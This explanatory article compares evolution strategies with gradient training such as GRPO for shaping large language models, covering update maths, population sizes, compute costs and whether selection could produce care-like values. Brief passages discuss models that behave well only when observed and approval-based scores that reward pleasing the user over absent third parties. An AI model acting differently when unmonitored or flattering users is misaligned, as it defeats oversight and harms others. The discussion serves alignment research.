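# Evolutionary search versus gradient training for shaping the values of large AI models

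## Two ways to change a model, and what counts as its values

Evolutionary search and gradient training are two families of methods for adjusting a neural network so that it scores better on some measure. Gradient training, the standard method, calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the measure, then shifts them all in the direction that improves it. Evolutionary search makes varied copies of the network, scores them, and uses the scores to produce the next version. Developers of large AI models rely almost entirely on gradient training to shape both what the models can do and how they treat people. Some people have proposed using evolutionary search instead, partly because natural selection seems to have produced animals that look after others, and they would like AI systems to do the same.

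A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function, billions of them in a large model, and training changes them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent manner, because the text includes both kind and cruel writing. Post-training is all the training that follows, including the stages that shape the model's conduct. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) describe a massive phase that combines supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, where it writes its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They argue that this phase works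 mainly by fitting models to behaviour that developers chose beforehand.

Backpropagation computes the gradient for a gradient step. It works backwards through the network, using the chain rule of calculus to find how fast the objective would rise or fall if only one parameter changed slightly, and it does this for every parameter. In a model with seven billion parameters, one pass produces seven billion of these rates, and the step then moves each parameter in the direction that improves the objective.

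A selection step uses far less information. Suppose someone makes thirty copies of a model, alters each copy's parameters slightly at random, and gives all thirty the same hundred arithmetic problems. If one copy solves 41 and another solves 38, those totals don't show which of the seven billion small differences between the two copies mattered, or whether most of them did harm. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) formally describes evolution strategies as querying only the fitness, or reward, which is the number that training is meant to raise, whereas gradient methods query its derivative. Because evolution strategies don't need a derivative, the fitness can be anything a person can compute, including a pass-or-fail mark, which has no derivative.

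Reinforcement learning complicates the contrast, because the score for a finished answer is often just a number there too. Gradient methods handle this by working with the probabilities of the answers. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used example, compares several answers to the same prompt. Backpropagation then finds how each parameter affects the probability of each answer, and the update makes the better answers more likely. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) distinguish the two approaches by what they vary at random. Policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, vary the actions, while evolution strategies vary the parameters. Both use trial and error, but only policy gradient methods use the known path from parameters to answer.

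Scoring whole variants has one advantage for work on values: a value appears in a pattern of conduct, and a single fitness score can cover a pattern. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used an evolution strategy for roughly this reason. The goal was a match between what a model can answer and what it reports it can answer. Standard gradient training, which goes example by example, does not easily capture this match because it is a relation between two separate outputs.

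### Three processes called evolution

The word "evolution" covers at least three different procedures in this literature, and claims about one often do not carry over to another.

An evolution strategy optimises a single model. It starts from one set of parameters, the parent, and makes offspring by adding random noise to it. The population size, N, is the number of offspring in one generation. After scoring the offspring, it moves the parent by the average of the noise, weighted by score, and discards them all, so none survive in the Darwinian sense. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on small Sudoku puzzles with thirty offspring per generation. Partway through the run, the share of offspring that beat their parent fell to zero, but the parent kept improving because the differences in score among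 the offspring still provided useful information.

Selection among whole models is closer to what a breeder does. A genetic algorithm keeps the best-scoring models and mutates or recombines them to produce the next generation. Population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combines selection with gradient training. It trains several models in parallel and periodically replaces the parameters and training settings (such as the size of each learning step) of a model that has fallen behind with those of a better one. It then varies the copied settings at random.

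The method has long been used in game-playing systems, but it has rarely been used to post-train language models, according to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026). Xu and colleagues tried it on models with four and nine billion parameters. They trained eight learners side by side. Selection copied parameters from strong learners to weak ones, and mutation changed only the settings. On four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use, these populations did better on average than eight independent runs with the same computing budget. Gradients made all the changes to the parameters, while selection determined which of those changes were carried forward and under what settings.

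Developers and customers also select among models, more loosely, whenever they keep one and retire another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces.

Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and population-based training all need someone to write a fitness function, but open-ended evolution does not. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, explain the difference through horse breeding. A breeder who mates the fastest horses has a goal, and a fitness function automates that kind of selection. Open-ended evolution has no target, and digital organisms instead compete for limited resources such as processor time or memory,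 with some surviving long enough to reproduce. *Genesis* (2026) notes that virtually every algorithm in evolutionary computation assumes a fitness function, although biological evolution has none. *TerraLingua* (2026) extends the open-ended approach to language models by studying an ecology of language-model agents. It defines open-endedness as the lack of a predefined final objective together with innovation that does not stop.

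The classic open-ended system is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990 and which Taylor (2014) reviews in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*. Ray placed one self-copying program in a block of computer memory. Copies filled the memory, the system deleted the oldest programs to make room, and occasional copying errors supplied variation. Faster-copying programs soon appeared, followed by parasites, short programs that could reproduce only by using the code of longer hosts. Resistant hosts and "hyperparasites" that exploited the parasites evolved later. Ray had not specified any of these behaviours. But every run eventually stopped producing anything significantly new, and the programming language limited the possible relationships from the start, because it let a program do little more to a neighbour than find and execute its code. A later system, Avida, did evolve complex features,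 but its makers had built in rewards for nine increasingly demanding tasks. Tierra therefore supports the claim that selection can produce behaviour that nobody programmed, but it gives little reason to expect any particular behaviour that one might want.

### From one offspring to billions of parameters

Evolution strategies go back to the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg, whose 1965 method compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. By around 2010, researchers had variants that replaced this comparison with a weighted sum over all the offspring. The approach was revived in 2017, when Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. With 1,440 parallel workers, their system learned to make a simulated humanoid walk in under ten minutes, but on most Atari games it needed three to ten times as much data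 as the gradient method they compared it with. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) applied a plain genetic algorithm to similar tasks, using networks of over four million parameters, the largest that a traditional evolutionary algorithm had evolved at the time.

Progress then stalled for some years. Salimans and colleagues had warned that the method's resemblance to measuring slopes in random directions suggested it would scale poorly as parameters multiply, although they added that the difficulty of the problem should matter more than the number of parameters. According to *ESSAM* (2026), evolutionary search over billions of parameters was "long considered hard". People who tried evolution on language models mostly applied it to a small part of the model, in one case the 325 parameters of a last layer. Then Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusted every parameter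 of models with up to eight billion of them. They used only thirty offspring per generation, where earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more, and reported better results than gradient-based reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. Sarkar and colleagues instead raised the population to over a million. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares the range of problems that models trained by each method can solve in repeated attempts. The results remain in dispute. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that the method makes models lose abilities they already had, and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replies that the evidence of forgetting comes from one model, one training task and one held-out benchmark.

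### What would count as care

All these results concern puzzles, games and mathematics, where answers are easy to score. Values are harder to define. Here, a model's values are its dispositions, meaning what it tends to favour across many situations, including ones its training did not cover. Hammond and colleagues caution against treating AI systems as people, but they consider it increasingly meaningful to ascribe dispositions to them. They also point out that these dispositions can be largely independent of any assigned goal.

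A care-like drive is a disposition to promote others' welfare that persists when no score rewards it. The term "care-like" leaves open whether the model feels anything. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) similarly argues that care between people involves concern for the other person's well-being for its own sake, and not only helpful actions, which many paid relationships also include.

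Suppose two home helpers visit an elderly man on alternate days. Their agency phones him every Friday to ask for a rating of each helper, and pays them bonuses based on the ratings. Both cook, tidy and ask about his hip, and nobody could tell them apart. Then the agency stops the calls and the bonuses. One helper no longer checks whether there is food in the fridge. The other still checks, and goes to the shop when it is empty. Only the second helper had anything like a drive to care, and the agency could not have learned this from the weeks of excellent ratings.

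The same man might ask her to leave his broken furniture on the shared staircase, where the woman upstairs could trip over it. Doing so would please him and would once have improved her rating. Care for the person one is serving and care for other people are separate dispositions, and they can conflict. Similarly, a language model's user is present and can express approval, but the other people its answers affect are usually absent, so a score built from users' reactions measures, at best, the model's care for the user.

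A model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so everything it has learned trivially persists without a score. The demanding test is whether the disposition holds in situations unlike the scored ones, especially when the model has reason to conclude that nobody is checking, and whether it survives later training for another purpose. Hammond and colleagues suggest test environments that imply an absence of monitoring, to catch agents that behave well only when observed. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which takes up the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of machines that care for people as a mother cares for her infant, similarly requires that once the network has acquired care, its own reward must not be able to alter it.

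Current models show caring behaviour but do not clearly meet that standard. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether models would comfort a struggling AI peer or give something up to help it. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38 per cent of cases, and other models in 27 to 32 per cent. Claude helped more when the peer expressed more distress and when helping required less sacrifice, as we would expect if its concern were real. But its helpfulness also varied with how the recipient was labelled and how the user described the research, which is harder to reconcile with a stable drive. The recipients were other AI models, so the results do not establish how any of these systems would treat a human third party.

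A drive can satisfy the definition wherever it came from. The second helper may have been kind all her life, or the bonus may have formed a habit that continued after it ended. But the origin matters a lot when choosing between selection and gradients. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes simulated agents that had to keep their internal states in balance to survive. Agents that could only observe a partner's condition did not help. They helped only when the designers had included the partner's distress in the agent's own drive function. Natural selection, by contrast, arguably produced parents who care for their young without anyone specifying parental care as a goal.

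The first question is whether selection can optimise a score that someone has already written, in a model with billions of parameters, with a practical amount of compute. The second is whether selection can produce a value, such as care for others, that nobody wrote into the score. Evidence that selection can do one of these is not evidence that it can do the other.

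## How an evolution strategy finds a useful direction among billions of parameters

An evolution strategy repeats a cycle simple enough to work through by hand. It works even on models with billions of parameters, and much recent research tries to explain why, because in theory it seems hopeless at that scale.

### One generation, step by step

The parent model is a list of d parameters, θ. For each of the N offspring, the program draws a list of d random numbers, ε_i, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies this list by a small noise scale, σ, and adds the result to the parent, so offspring i has the parameters θ + σε_i. Every offspring then attempts the same problems and receives a score, R_i. In the implementation by Qiu and colleagues, each offspring always writes its most probable next word, so two offspring can score differently only because their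 parameters differ.

The program next converts the scores to z-scores. It subtracts the average score of the population and divides by the standard deviation, so an average offspring gets 0 and an offspring one standard deviation above average gets 1. Finally, the parent moves by the average of the noise lists, each weighted by its z-score:

θ_new = θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

The step size, α, controls how far the parent moves.

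Suppose a model has only two parameters, currently 2 and 5, and we test four of its offspring on 100 questions. The scores are invented, and σ and α are both 0.1.

| Offspring | Noise ε | Parameters | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | (2.10, 5.05) | 47 | 1.4 |
| B | (0.5, −1.0) | (2.05, 4.90) | 41 | 0.2 |
| C | (−0.5, 1.5) | (1.95, 5.15) | 39 | −0.2 |
| D | (−1.5, −0.5) | (1.85, 4.95) | 33 | −1.4 |

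The average score is 40 and the standard deviation is 5, which gives the z-scores in the last column. For the first parameter, the weighted noise adds up to 1.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 2.1 = 3.7. Dividing by four and multiplying by α gives a move of 0.0925. For the second parameter, the sum is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.9, and the move is 0.0225. The new parent is (2.0925, 5.0225).

Offspring D had the worst score and the most influence on the update. Its noise lowered the first parameter, so its negative weight pushed that parameter up. The calculation doesn't use the parent's own score, so the update would have been the same even if the parent had scored 50, better than all four offspring.

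Now suppose the second parameter has no effect on the score. Then it moved by 0.0225 only because the noise in A and D happened to line up with their scores. In a large model, almost all of the movement is accidental in this way.

### Why the average points uphill

A pass-or-fail score has no slope to follow, but its average over noisy copies of the model has one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly whenever a certain parameter exceeds 3, and the parameter is now 2.9. The score is 0, and a tiny change leaves it at 0. If we add noise with σ = 0.1 to the parameter, about 16 per cent of the noisy copies land above 3. If the parameter were 2.95, about 31 per cent would. The average score of the copies therefore rises smoothly as the original model's parameter approaches 3, even though the original model's score stays at 0.

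Sarkar and colleagues set out the general version. Let J(θ) be the average score over all the noisy copies that a parent at θ could produce. This is a smoothed version of the original score, and it has a gradient even where the original jumps. To find that gradient, consider one particular noisy model, x. Moving the parent does not change x's score, but it does change how likely the noise is to produce x. For normally distributed noise, the logarithm of that likelihood changes at the rate (x − θ)/σ², which is the same as ε/σ. Weighting by the score and averaging gives

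∇J(θ) = (1/σ) × the average of ε × R(θ + σε)

The average of noise times score thus estimates the slope of the smoothed score. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change this estimate on average, because the noise averages to zero. Dividing the scores by their spread changes only the length of the step. Qiu and colleagues also drop the factor 1/σ, since changing α can make up for it.

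### The objection from dimension

An estimate of this kind should get worse as the number of parameters grows, because each score describes only one random direction. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 proof by Jamieson, Nowak and Recht about smooth convex functions, which are shaped like a single bowl. They proved that on these functions, any method that learns only which of two points is better needs a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters.

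A 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues was even more discouraging. As Qiu and colleagues summarise it, the amount of exploration needed when varying parameters grows with the square of the number of parameters. When varying actions, as reinforcement learning does, it depends on the number of dimensions of an action and on the fourth power of the length of the task. Long tasks therefore favour varying parameters, but a language model has so many parameters that varying actions would still seem to need less exploration.

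Dailey and colleagues used thirty offspring per generation. Over 500 generations, that makes 15,000 scored copies, or about one for every 470,000 parameters, which is far too few to measure each parameter's effect even once.

### One step uphill and 15,000 sideways

Dailey and colleagues calculate how badly a single update is aimed. Let g be the gradient of the score at the parent. Its length, ‖g‖, is how steeply the score rises in the best direction. We can split each list of noise into a part along the gradient, of size u_i, and a remainder at right angles to it. Because the noise is normal and has no preferred direction, u_i is also a normal random number with standard deviation 1.

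We assume for now that the score is linear near the parent, so it rises at a constant rate along the gradient and does not change in directions perpendicular to it. Offspring i then scores σ‖g‖u_i more than the parent. With enough offspring, the average score matches the parent's and the standard deviation is σ‖g‖. Converting to z-scores subtracts the average and divides by σ‖g‖, which leaves Z_i = u_i, the component of the offspring's noise along the gradient.

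Substituting this into the update shows that the parent moves along the gradient by (α/N) times the sum of the u_i². Each square averages 1, so the expected movement is α, regardless of the number of parameters or offspring. Offspring displaced uphill move the parent uphill, and so do offspring displaced downhill, because their weights are negative.

Across the gradient, each offspring contributes a list of d − 1 numbers of typical size 1, and the length of such a list is about √(d − 1). The contributions point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so the sum of N of them is only √N times as long as one. After dividing by N, the sideways movement is

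α × √((d − 1)/N)

With seven billion parameters and thirty offspring, this comes to about 15,000α. For every metre the step moves uphill, it moves about fifteen kilometres in directions unrelated to the score. A step based on a single offspring, weighted in the same way, would move about 84 kilometres sideways for each metre uphill. Averaging therefore helps a great deal, but the step is still almost perpendicular to the gradient, at an angle of 89.996 degrees.

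The sideways travel matters less than one would expect. On a perfectly even slope it costs nothing at all: a hiker who walks fifteen kilometres along a level path and climbs one metre on the way has still climbed one metre. Real landscapes curve, though, and a long sideways walk eventually leads off the ridge. Dailey and colleagues add this to their model and find that the expected gain from a step is approximately

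αρ‖g‖ − (α²/2N) × tr[Q]

The first term is the gain from moving uphill. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the scores reflect the slope, given imperfect scoring and curvature. The second term is the loss from moving sideways, where tr[Q] is the downward curvature of the score summed over all d directions. If the score is nearly flat in most directions, this sum stays small even when d is in the billions.

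Adding offspring eventually stops helping because a larger N reduces only the second term of the formula. Once that term is negligible, the step achieves the largest gain it can. Dailey and colleagues checked this on versions of a seven-billion-parameter model saved during its Sudoku training. For each population size, they drew thirty independent updates and measured how much each improved the score. The average improvement rose with population size and levelled off at around thirty offspring, while the step kept getting shorter.

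The same formula implies that progress will stall. As the model nears the best score it can reach, the slope ‖g‖ shrinks, which reduces the gain, but the loss from sideways movement stays the same. Further improvement then requires a smaller step size or a larger population.

"Flat" describes only the measured score. Moving the parameters in a direction that leaves a Sudoku score unchanged may still alter how the model treats people, and movement in flat directions accumulates over hundreds of steps.

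### Progress when every offspring is worse

Dailey and colleagues wanted to find out how a parent can keep improving when all its offspring are worse. They took saved versions of a model from training runs on Sudoku and on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression with a given value. They made 300 noisy copies of each version at each of several noise scales.

Adding noise to the original model's parameters left the average score roughly unchanged but widened the spread, so many copies scored higher than the original. After 100 generations, larger noise consistently lowered the score. After 500 generations on Sudoku, copies made at the noise scale used in training scored several standard deviations below the model they were copied from. Training had moved that model to a high-scoring region, where a random change of that size nearly always lowered the score.

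Even among these inferior copies, directions that did relatively well at large noise scales also tended to do relatively well at small ones. Dailey and colleagues attribute this to the fact that random noise vectors in very many dimensions all have nearly the same length. With seven billion parameters, their lengths typically differ by less than a thousandth of one per cent. Every offspring therefore ends up almost exactly the same distance from the parent, and that distance lowers their scores by similar amounts. Subtracting the population's average score removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences depend partly on which copies moved somewhat in a direction that improves the score.

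When Dailey and colleagues made the noise four or ten times smaller, more of the offspring beat their parent, but training made significantly less progress. A model's score fluctuates irregularly as its parameters change, and over very short distances these fluctuations hide the slope. If the noise is too large, curvature hides the slope instead. Theorists, including Duchi and colleagues in 2015, had already described this trade-off.

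Dailey and colleagues tested whether the method works by finding good offspring, in which case following the best one should work at least as well as averaging. In each generation, they picked the highest-scoring of the thirty noise lists, shrank it to the length of an ordinary update, and moved the parent in that direction alone. The parent still improved over 500 generations, but clearly less than with the averaged update. In the linear model, the best of thirty lists points about two units uphill, which suggests that after shrinking it would move the parent about 0.37α uphill, compared with α for the averaged update.

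In the linear model used by Dailey and colleagues, the expected step lies exactly along the gradient, and everything else in the step is noise, which they treat as a drawback. Their claim to a new paradigm of optimisation, different from both gradient descent and other evolutionary methods, therefore seems too strong. "Noisy gradient ascent" is a better description than "survival of the fittest". Sarkar and colleagues also prove that the update converges to the ordinary gradient if the noise scale shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters, d, grows. For seven billion parameters, 1/√d is about 0.000012, whereas Dailey and colleagues used a noise scale of 0.001. The theorem concerns a limit and sets no cut-off for a model of a given size, so it shows what the method approximates when the noise is small, but not that practical runs behave this way.

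The difference between averaging and selecting matters for breeding a caring model. Suppose one of thirty offspring was exceptionally considerate and the other twenty-nine all received the same lower mark. A genetic algorithm would keep the considerate one intact, at least for a generation. An evolution strategy would give it a z-score of about 5.4, the highest possible in a population of thirty. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, the parent would then move about nine per cent of the way towards that offspring, and the offspring itself would be discarded. The parent would become more considerate only if nine per cent of the parameter change produced at least a little of the effect. An evolution strategy can therefore amplify a disposition that grows gradually as the parameters change, but it would probably lose one that appeared only when the whole change was in place.

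### How few directions matter

The explanation so far depends on most directions barely changing the score. A mixing desk with seven billion sliders, of which only 200 connect to the loudspeakers, illustrates why this helps. Someone who moves all the sliders at random will hear only the effect of those 200, and can find a good sound about as quickly as on a desk with only 200 sliders. The effective dimension is the number of independent directions that noticeably change the score, here 200. In a neural network, these directions would normally be combinations of many parameters, so looking for a few important parameters would not find them.

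El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues prove a version of this idea for a search that resembles Rechenberg's original strategy of one parent and one offspring. They assume that the score depends on the d parameters only through k combinations of them, with k smaller than d. If comparisons are reliable, the number needed to get within ε of a level point grows as k/ε², rather than the classical d/ε². Running the search does not require knowing which combinations matter or how many there are. The researchers call their assumption an abstraction and do not claim that real models satisfy it exactly. As evidence that fine-tuning comes close, they cite a 2021 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues, which found that adjusting a language model through a small number of combined parameters often works about as well as adjusting all of them.

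Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, make a similar argument for evolution strategies. They propose that a few strongly curved directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning, which would explain why about thirty offspring are enough. They use the same idea to explain why, when training settings stay fixed, the score often rises, peaks and then declines under both evolution strategies and GRPO. Cognizant, whose laboratory worked on the study, adds in a summary, *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), that larger models have a lower effective dimension of curvature. If that holds, the search would become easier as models grow. The same laboratory produced the studies by Qiu and colleagues and by Dailey and colleagues, so the three studies support one another less than independent ones would.

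All the offspring can be worse than their parent even when the effective dimension is low and noise in the flat directions does no harm. According to the formulas of Dailey and colleagues, the average offspring at the best noise scale falls below its parent by up to half the square root of the effective dimension, measured in standard deviations. With an effective dimension of 100, that is up to five standard deviations, and the best of thirty random draws is typically only about two above the average. A hundred curved directions among seven billion would therefore be enough to make every offspring worse, even though almost all of the sideways movement would be harmless.

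*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports an experiment in which researchers restored the original values of the parameters that an evolution strategy had changed least. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had undone a high proportion of the changes. In three of the four models, for example, about 93 per cent of the changes were no larger than 0.0015. The gains therefore depend on a minority of the parameters, but in a seven-billion-parameter model the remaining 7 per cent is still roughly half a billion numbers. The experiment shows that many of the individual changes were unnecessary, but not how many independent directions the others make up.

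### A neighbourhood full of specialists

Pretraining may also place useful variants near the model's original parameters. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how often a random change makes a pretrained model better at a task. They define the density of solutions as the probability that a noisy copy beats the original by at least a chosen margin. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, this density rose steadily with size. Improved variants are rare around a small model but so dense around a large one that Gan and Isola compare its surroundings to a thicket.

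Most of these variants help with only some tasks. Gan and Isola scored 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. The copies that improved most on one task often got worse on others, and the rankings for different tasks had less in common in larger models. They also built a method that draws thousands of random variants, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote, without taking any steps. It mostly matched or beat standard training methods using the same amount of training compute, which would be impossible if useful variants were rare. They caution that part of the gain comes from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

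A small experiment by Gan and Isola shows where the thicket comes from. They trained a simple network to continue curves, then added noise and looked for variants that could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, no nearby variant came close. A network pretrained on waves, lines and other shapes had many neighbours that did well, each continuing the curve like one of the shapes it had seen. A network pretrained only on lines was already nearly perfect, and noise could not improve it. The useful variety came from what the network had learned before the search began. If the same is true of conduct, searching near a pretrained model will mostly bring out dispositions latent in its training text. That would help someone who wants to select for kindness, since the text contains plenty of it, but the kindness would have come from the text rather than from the selection.

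A later retest, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), supports a weaker version of the claim. It repeated the search on 18 models, drawing 300 noisy variants at each noise scale. When it scored variants again on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of one in five qualified as experts. Useful variants do exist near many models, but a high score on one test is weak evidence that a particular variant is useful.

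Gan and Isola's results are consistent with those of Dailey and colleagues. Gan and Isola found good neighbours all around pretrained models. Dailey and colleagues also found many superior offspring at the start of their runs, but found none later in training. Selecting the best variant is therefore most promising in the first generations, while averaging can keep working after that.

### The case against searching every parameter

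Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HYPER-ES*, call evolution strategies "highly ineffective" when applied directly to models with billions of parameters. They prove that as the number of dimensions grows, even the best-aligned direction in a limited random population becomes perpendicular to any useful direction. They argue that the differences in score between offspring then give little indication of which way to move, and that repeated updates turn into a random walk away from the pretrained model.

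Gu and colleagues instead use gradients to find the directions and evolution to combine them. They first divide the training data into up to ten portions and run GRPO on each for about seven steps. Each run produces a small set of changes through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. An evolution strategy then searches for the best mixture of these changes. For a model with half a billion parameters, this reduces the search to 960 numbers. On mathematical reasoning, they report results up to one per cent better than GRPO alone, with ten per cent fewer gradient updates.

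The geometry in their proof is correct, and it agrees with the figure of 15,000 to one. But a step can be almost perpendicular to the gradient and still raise the reward as much as intended, provided the sideways movement does little to lower it. The proof shows that most of each step is wasted, but it doesn't show that the waste does harm. Gu and colleagues' argument about the random walk assumes that the useful part of each step is negligible, and the curvature account contradicts this assumption. Their experiments also used models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, at the small end of the range, where Gan and Isola found good variants to be scarcer. Several of the same researchers also worked on *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, which reports gains from adjusting every parameter. Their criticism is more persuasive as a point about waste, because a few gradient steps,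 which take little compute, can find directions that random noise finds only very inefficiently.

### How many offspring the method needs

Reported population sizes vary enormously, and sources disagree even about the 2017 work by Salimans and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues include it among earlier implementations with 10,000 offspring or more, while Sarkar and colleagues put its maximum at 1,440. The system also had 1,440 parallel workers, so one figure may count workers and the other scored copies. Even 1,440 is 48 times the population of 30 that Qiu and colleagues used.

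Most of this difference probably comes from the starting point. The earlier networks began with random parameters, while Qiu and colleagues began with models that could already use language and do some arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues used simplified noise to train a language model from scratch, and they likewise found that this required their very large populations.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* tested population size more systematically, training models of three sizes on GSM8K. The rewards after 300 updates were:

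| Model size | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 3 billion | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

For the smallest model, sixteen offspring did noticeably worse than sixty-four. For the two larger models, the difference was less than 0.01. The researchers conclude that larger models need smaller populations, which fits the idea that good directions become easier to find as models grow. But the three-billion-parameter model already scored 0.89 with eight offspring, so a larger population had little room to improve the result. A harder task would test the claim better. The largest model in this comparison is also far smaller than a frontier system, so the trend is a weak basis for predicting how many offspring such a system would need.

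Very small populations cause a separate problem because of how the program processes scores. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) created offspring in pairs, adding noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. The difference in score within each pair shows which way to move. With only two pairs, or four offspring, converting these differences to z-scores destroys most of that information. If the first pair differs by one correct answer and the second by none, their z-scores are +1 and −1. The z-scores would be the same if the first pair differed by nine answers, so the step is the same size whether the difference is nearly meaningless or decisive.

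Unprocessed differences do not have this defect, because the step shrinks when the differences shrink. Cho and Han compared the two versions on models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TREC, a test of classifying questions. They kept the population at two pairs and changed only whether z-scores were used. With z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations of model and task. Without them, accuracy improved in five combinations and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, rose from about 47 per cent to about 55 per cent on GSM8K.

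Cho and Han also considered whether the small populations had failed because of ties. When a test has few questions and marks each answer right or wrong, both members of a pair often get the same total, and that pair contributes nothing. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with sixteen questions per generation, they measured ties in about 19 per cent of pairs. Both pairs in a generation would tie only about 4 per cent of the time, too rarely to explain a collapse. A graded score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, avoids ties almost entirely. Earlier researchers had trained successfully with a single pair using that score.

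*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, by contrast, reports that z-scores raised rewards throughout training. Both findings can be true if the benefit of z-scores depends on population size. Thirty scores are enough to estimate reasonably well how much scores typically vary, but two differences are far too few. Cho and Han do not claim that two pairs are always enough, and they tested only models that could already do part of the task. For those models, their experiment shows that z-scores caused the collapse, because runs with the same number of offspring but no z-scores did not collapse.

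## What each method costs in computation, memory and time

An evolution strategy with thirty offspring per generation runs thirty versions of a large model to produce one update. Gradient training runs only one version, but it does more computation on each answer and stores far more numbers. An evolution strategy therefore needs much less memory and network traffic, but it saves less arithmetic and may save none.

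### One update of a seven-billion-parameter model

Suppose a seven-billion-parameter model writes 4,096 answers to mathematics problems for each update, and each answer is 500 tokens (words or word fragments) long, for a total of about two million tokens. GRPO might collect these answers by sampling eight for each of 512 problems, while an evolution strategy might give 128 problems to each of 32 offspring.

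Running the 7-billion-parameter model forwards takes about 14 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. By the usual rule of thumb, the backward pass takes twice as many, because it calculates how the score depends on both the parameters and the inputs of each layer.

An evolution strategy needs only the forward passes that generate the answers. GRPO also generates answers, then runs a forward and a backward pass over them to compute the gradient. Common versions add two more forward passes. One computes how probable the answers were before the update, and the other computes how probable they are under a fixed reference model, so that training can limit how far the new model moves from it. If the backward pass counts as two forward passes, these versions of GRPO use the arithmetic of six forward passes per token, compared with one for the evolution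 strategy.

| Cost of one update | Evolution strategy | GRPO on all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ operations | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations |
| Memory for parameters and optimiser | 14 GB | 112 GB |
| Data that each GPU sends | under 1 kB | about 28 GB |

An H100, a GPU widely used for AI, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, the evolution strategy's arithmetic would take half a minute and GRPO's nearly three minutes. Real systems are slower, especially when generating answers, because they produce one token at a time and spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. GRPO's gradient passes use the GPU much more efficiently because they process all the tokens of a finished answer together. An evolution strategy avoids these passes, so it saves less time than the sixfold difference in arithmetic suggests.

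A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Gradient training adds two bytes per parameter for the gradient and, with the popular Adam optimiser, eight bytes for two running averages of past gradients. It usually also keeps a more precise four-byte copy of each parameter, because many steps are too small to register in two bytes. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, which is more than the 80 gigabytes one H100 holds. Backpropagation must also store the intermediate results of the forward pass until it has used them to compute the gradient. An evolution strategy can discard these results immediately. It also doesn't need to store the random noise it adds to the parameters, because it can recreate the same noise later from the random-number generator's seed.

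Training a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO would take 224 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, which developers can split across three or more GPUs. Sarkar and colleagues, who trained a model of this size on 32 GPUs, describe GRPO as infeasible in that setting because of Adam's memory use, which is true for their setup but not for GRPO in general. An evolution strategy also loses part of its memory advantage if it uses Adam, as Sarkar and colleagues did in a different experiment. Adam's two running averages would add 28 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model, even at two bytes per value.

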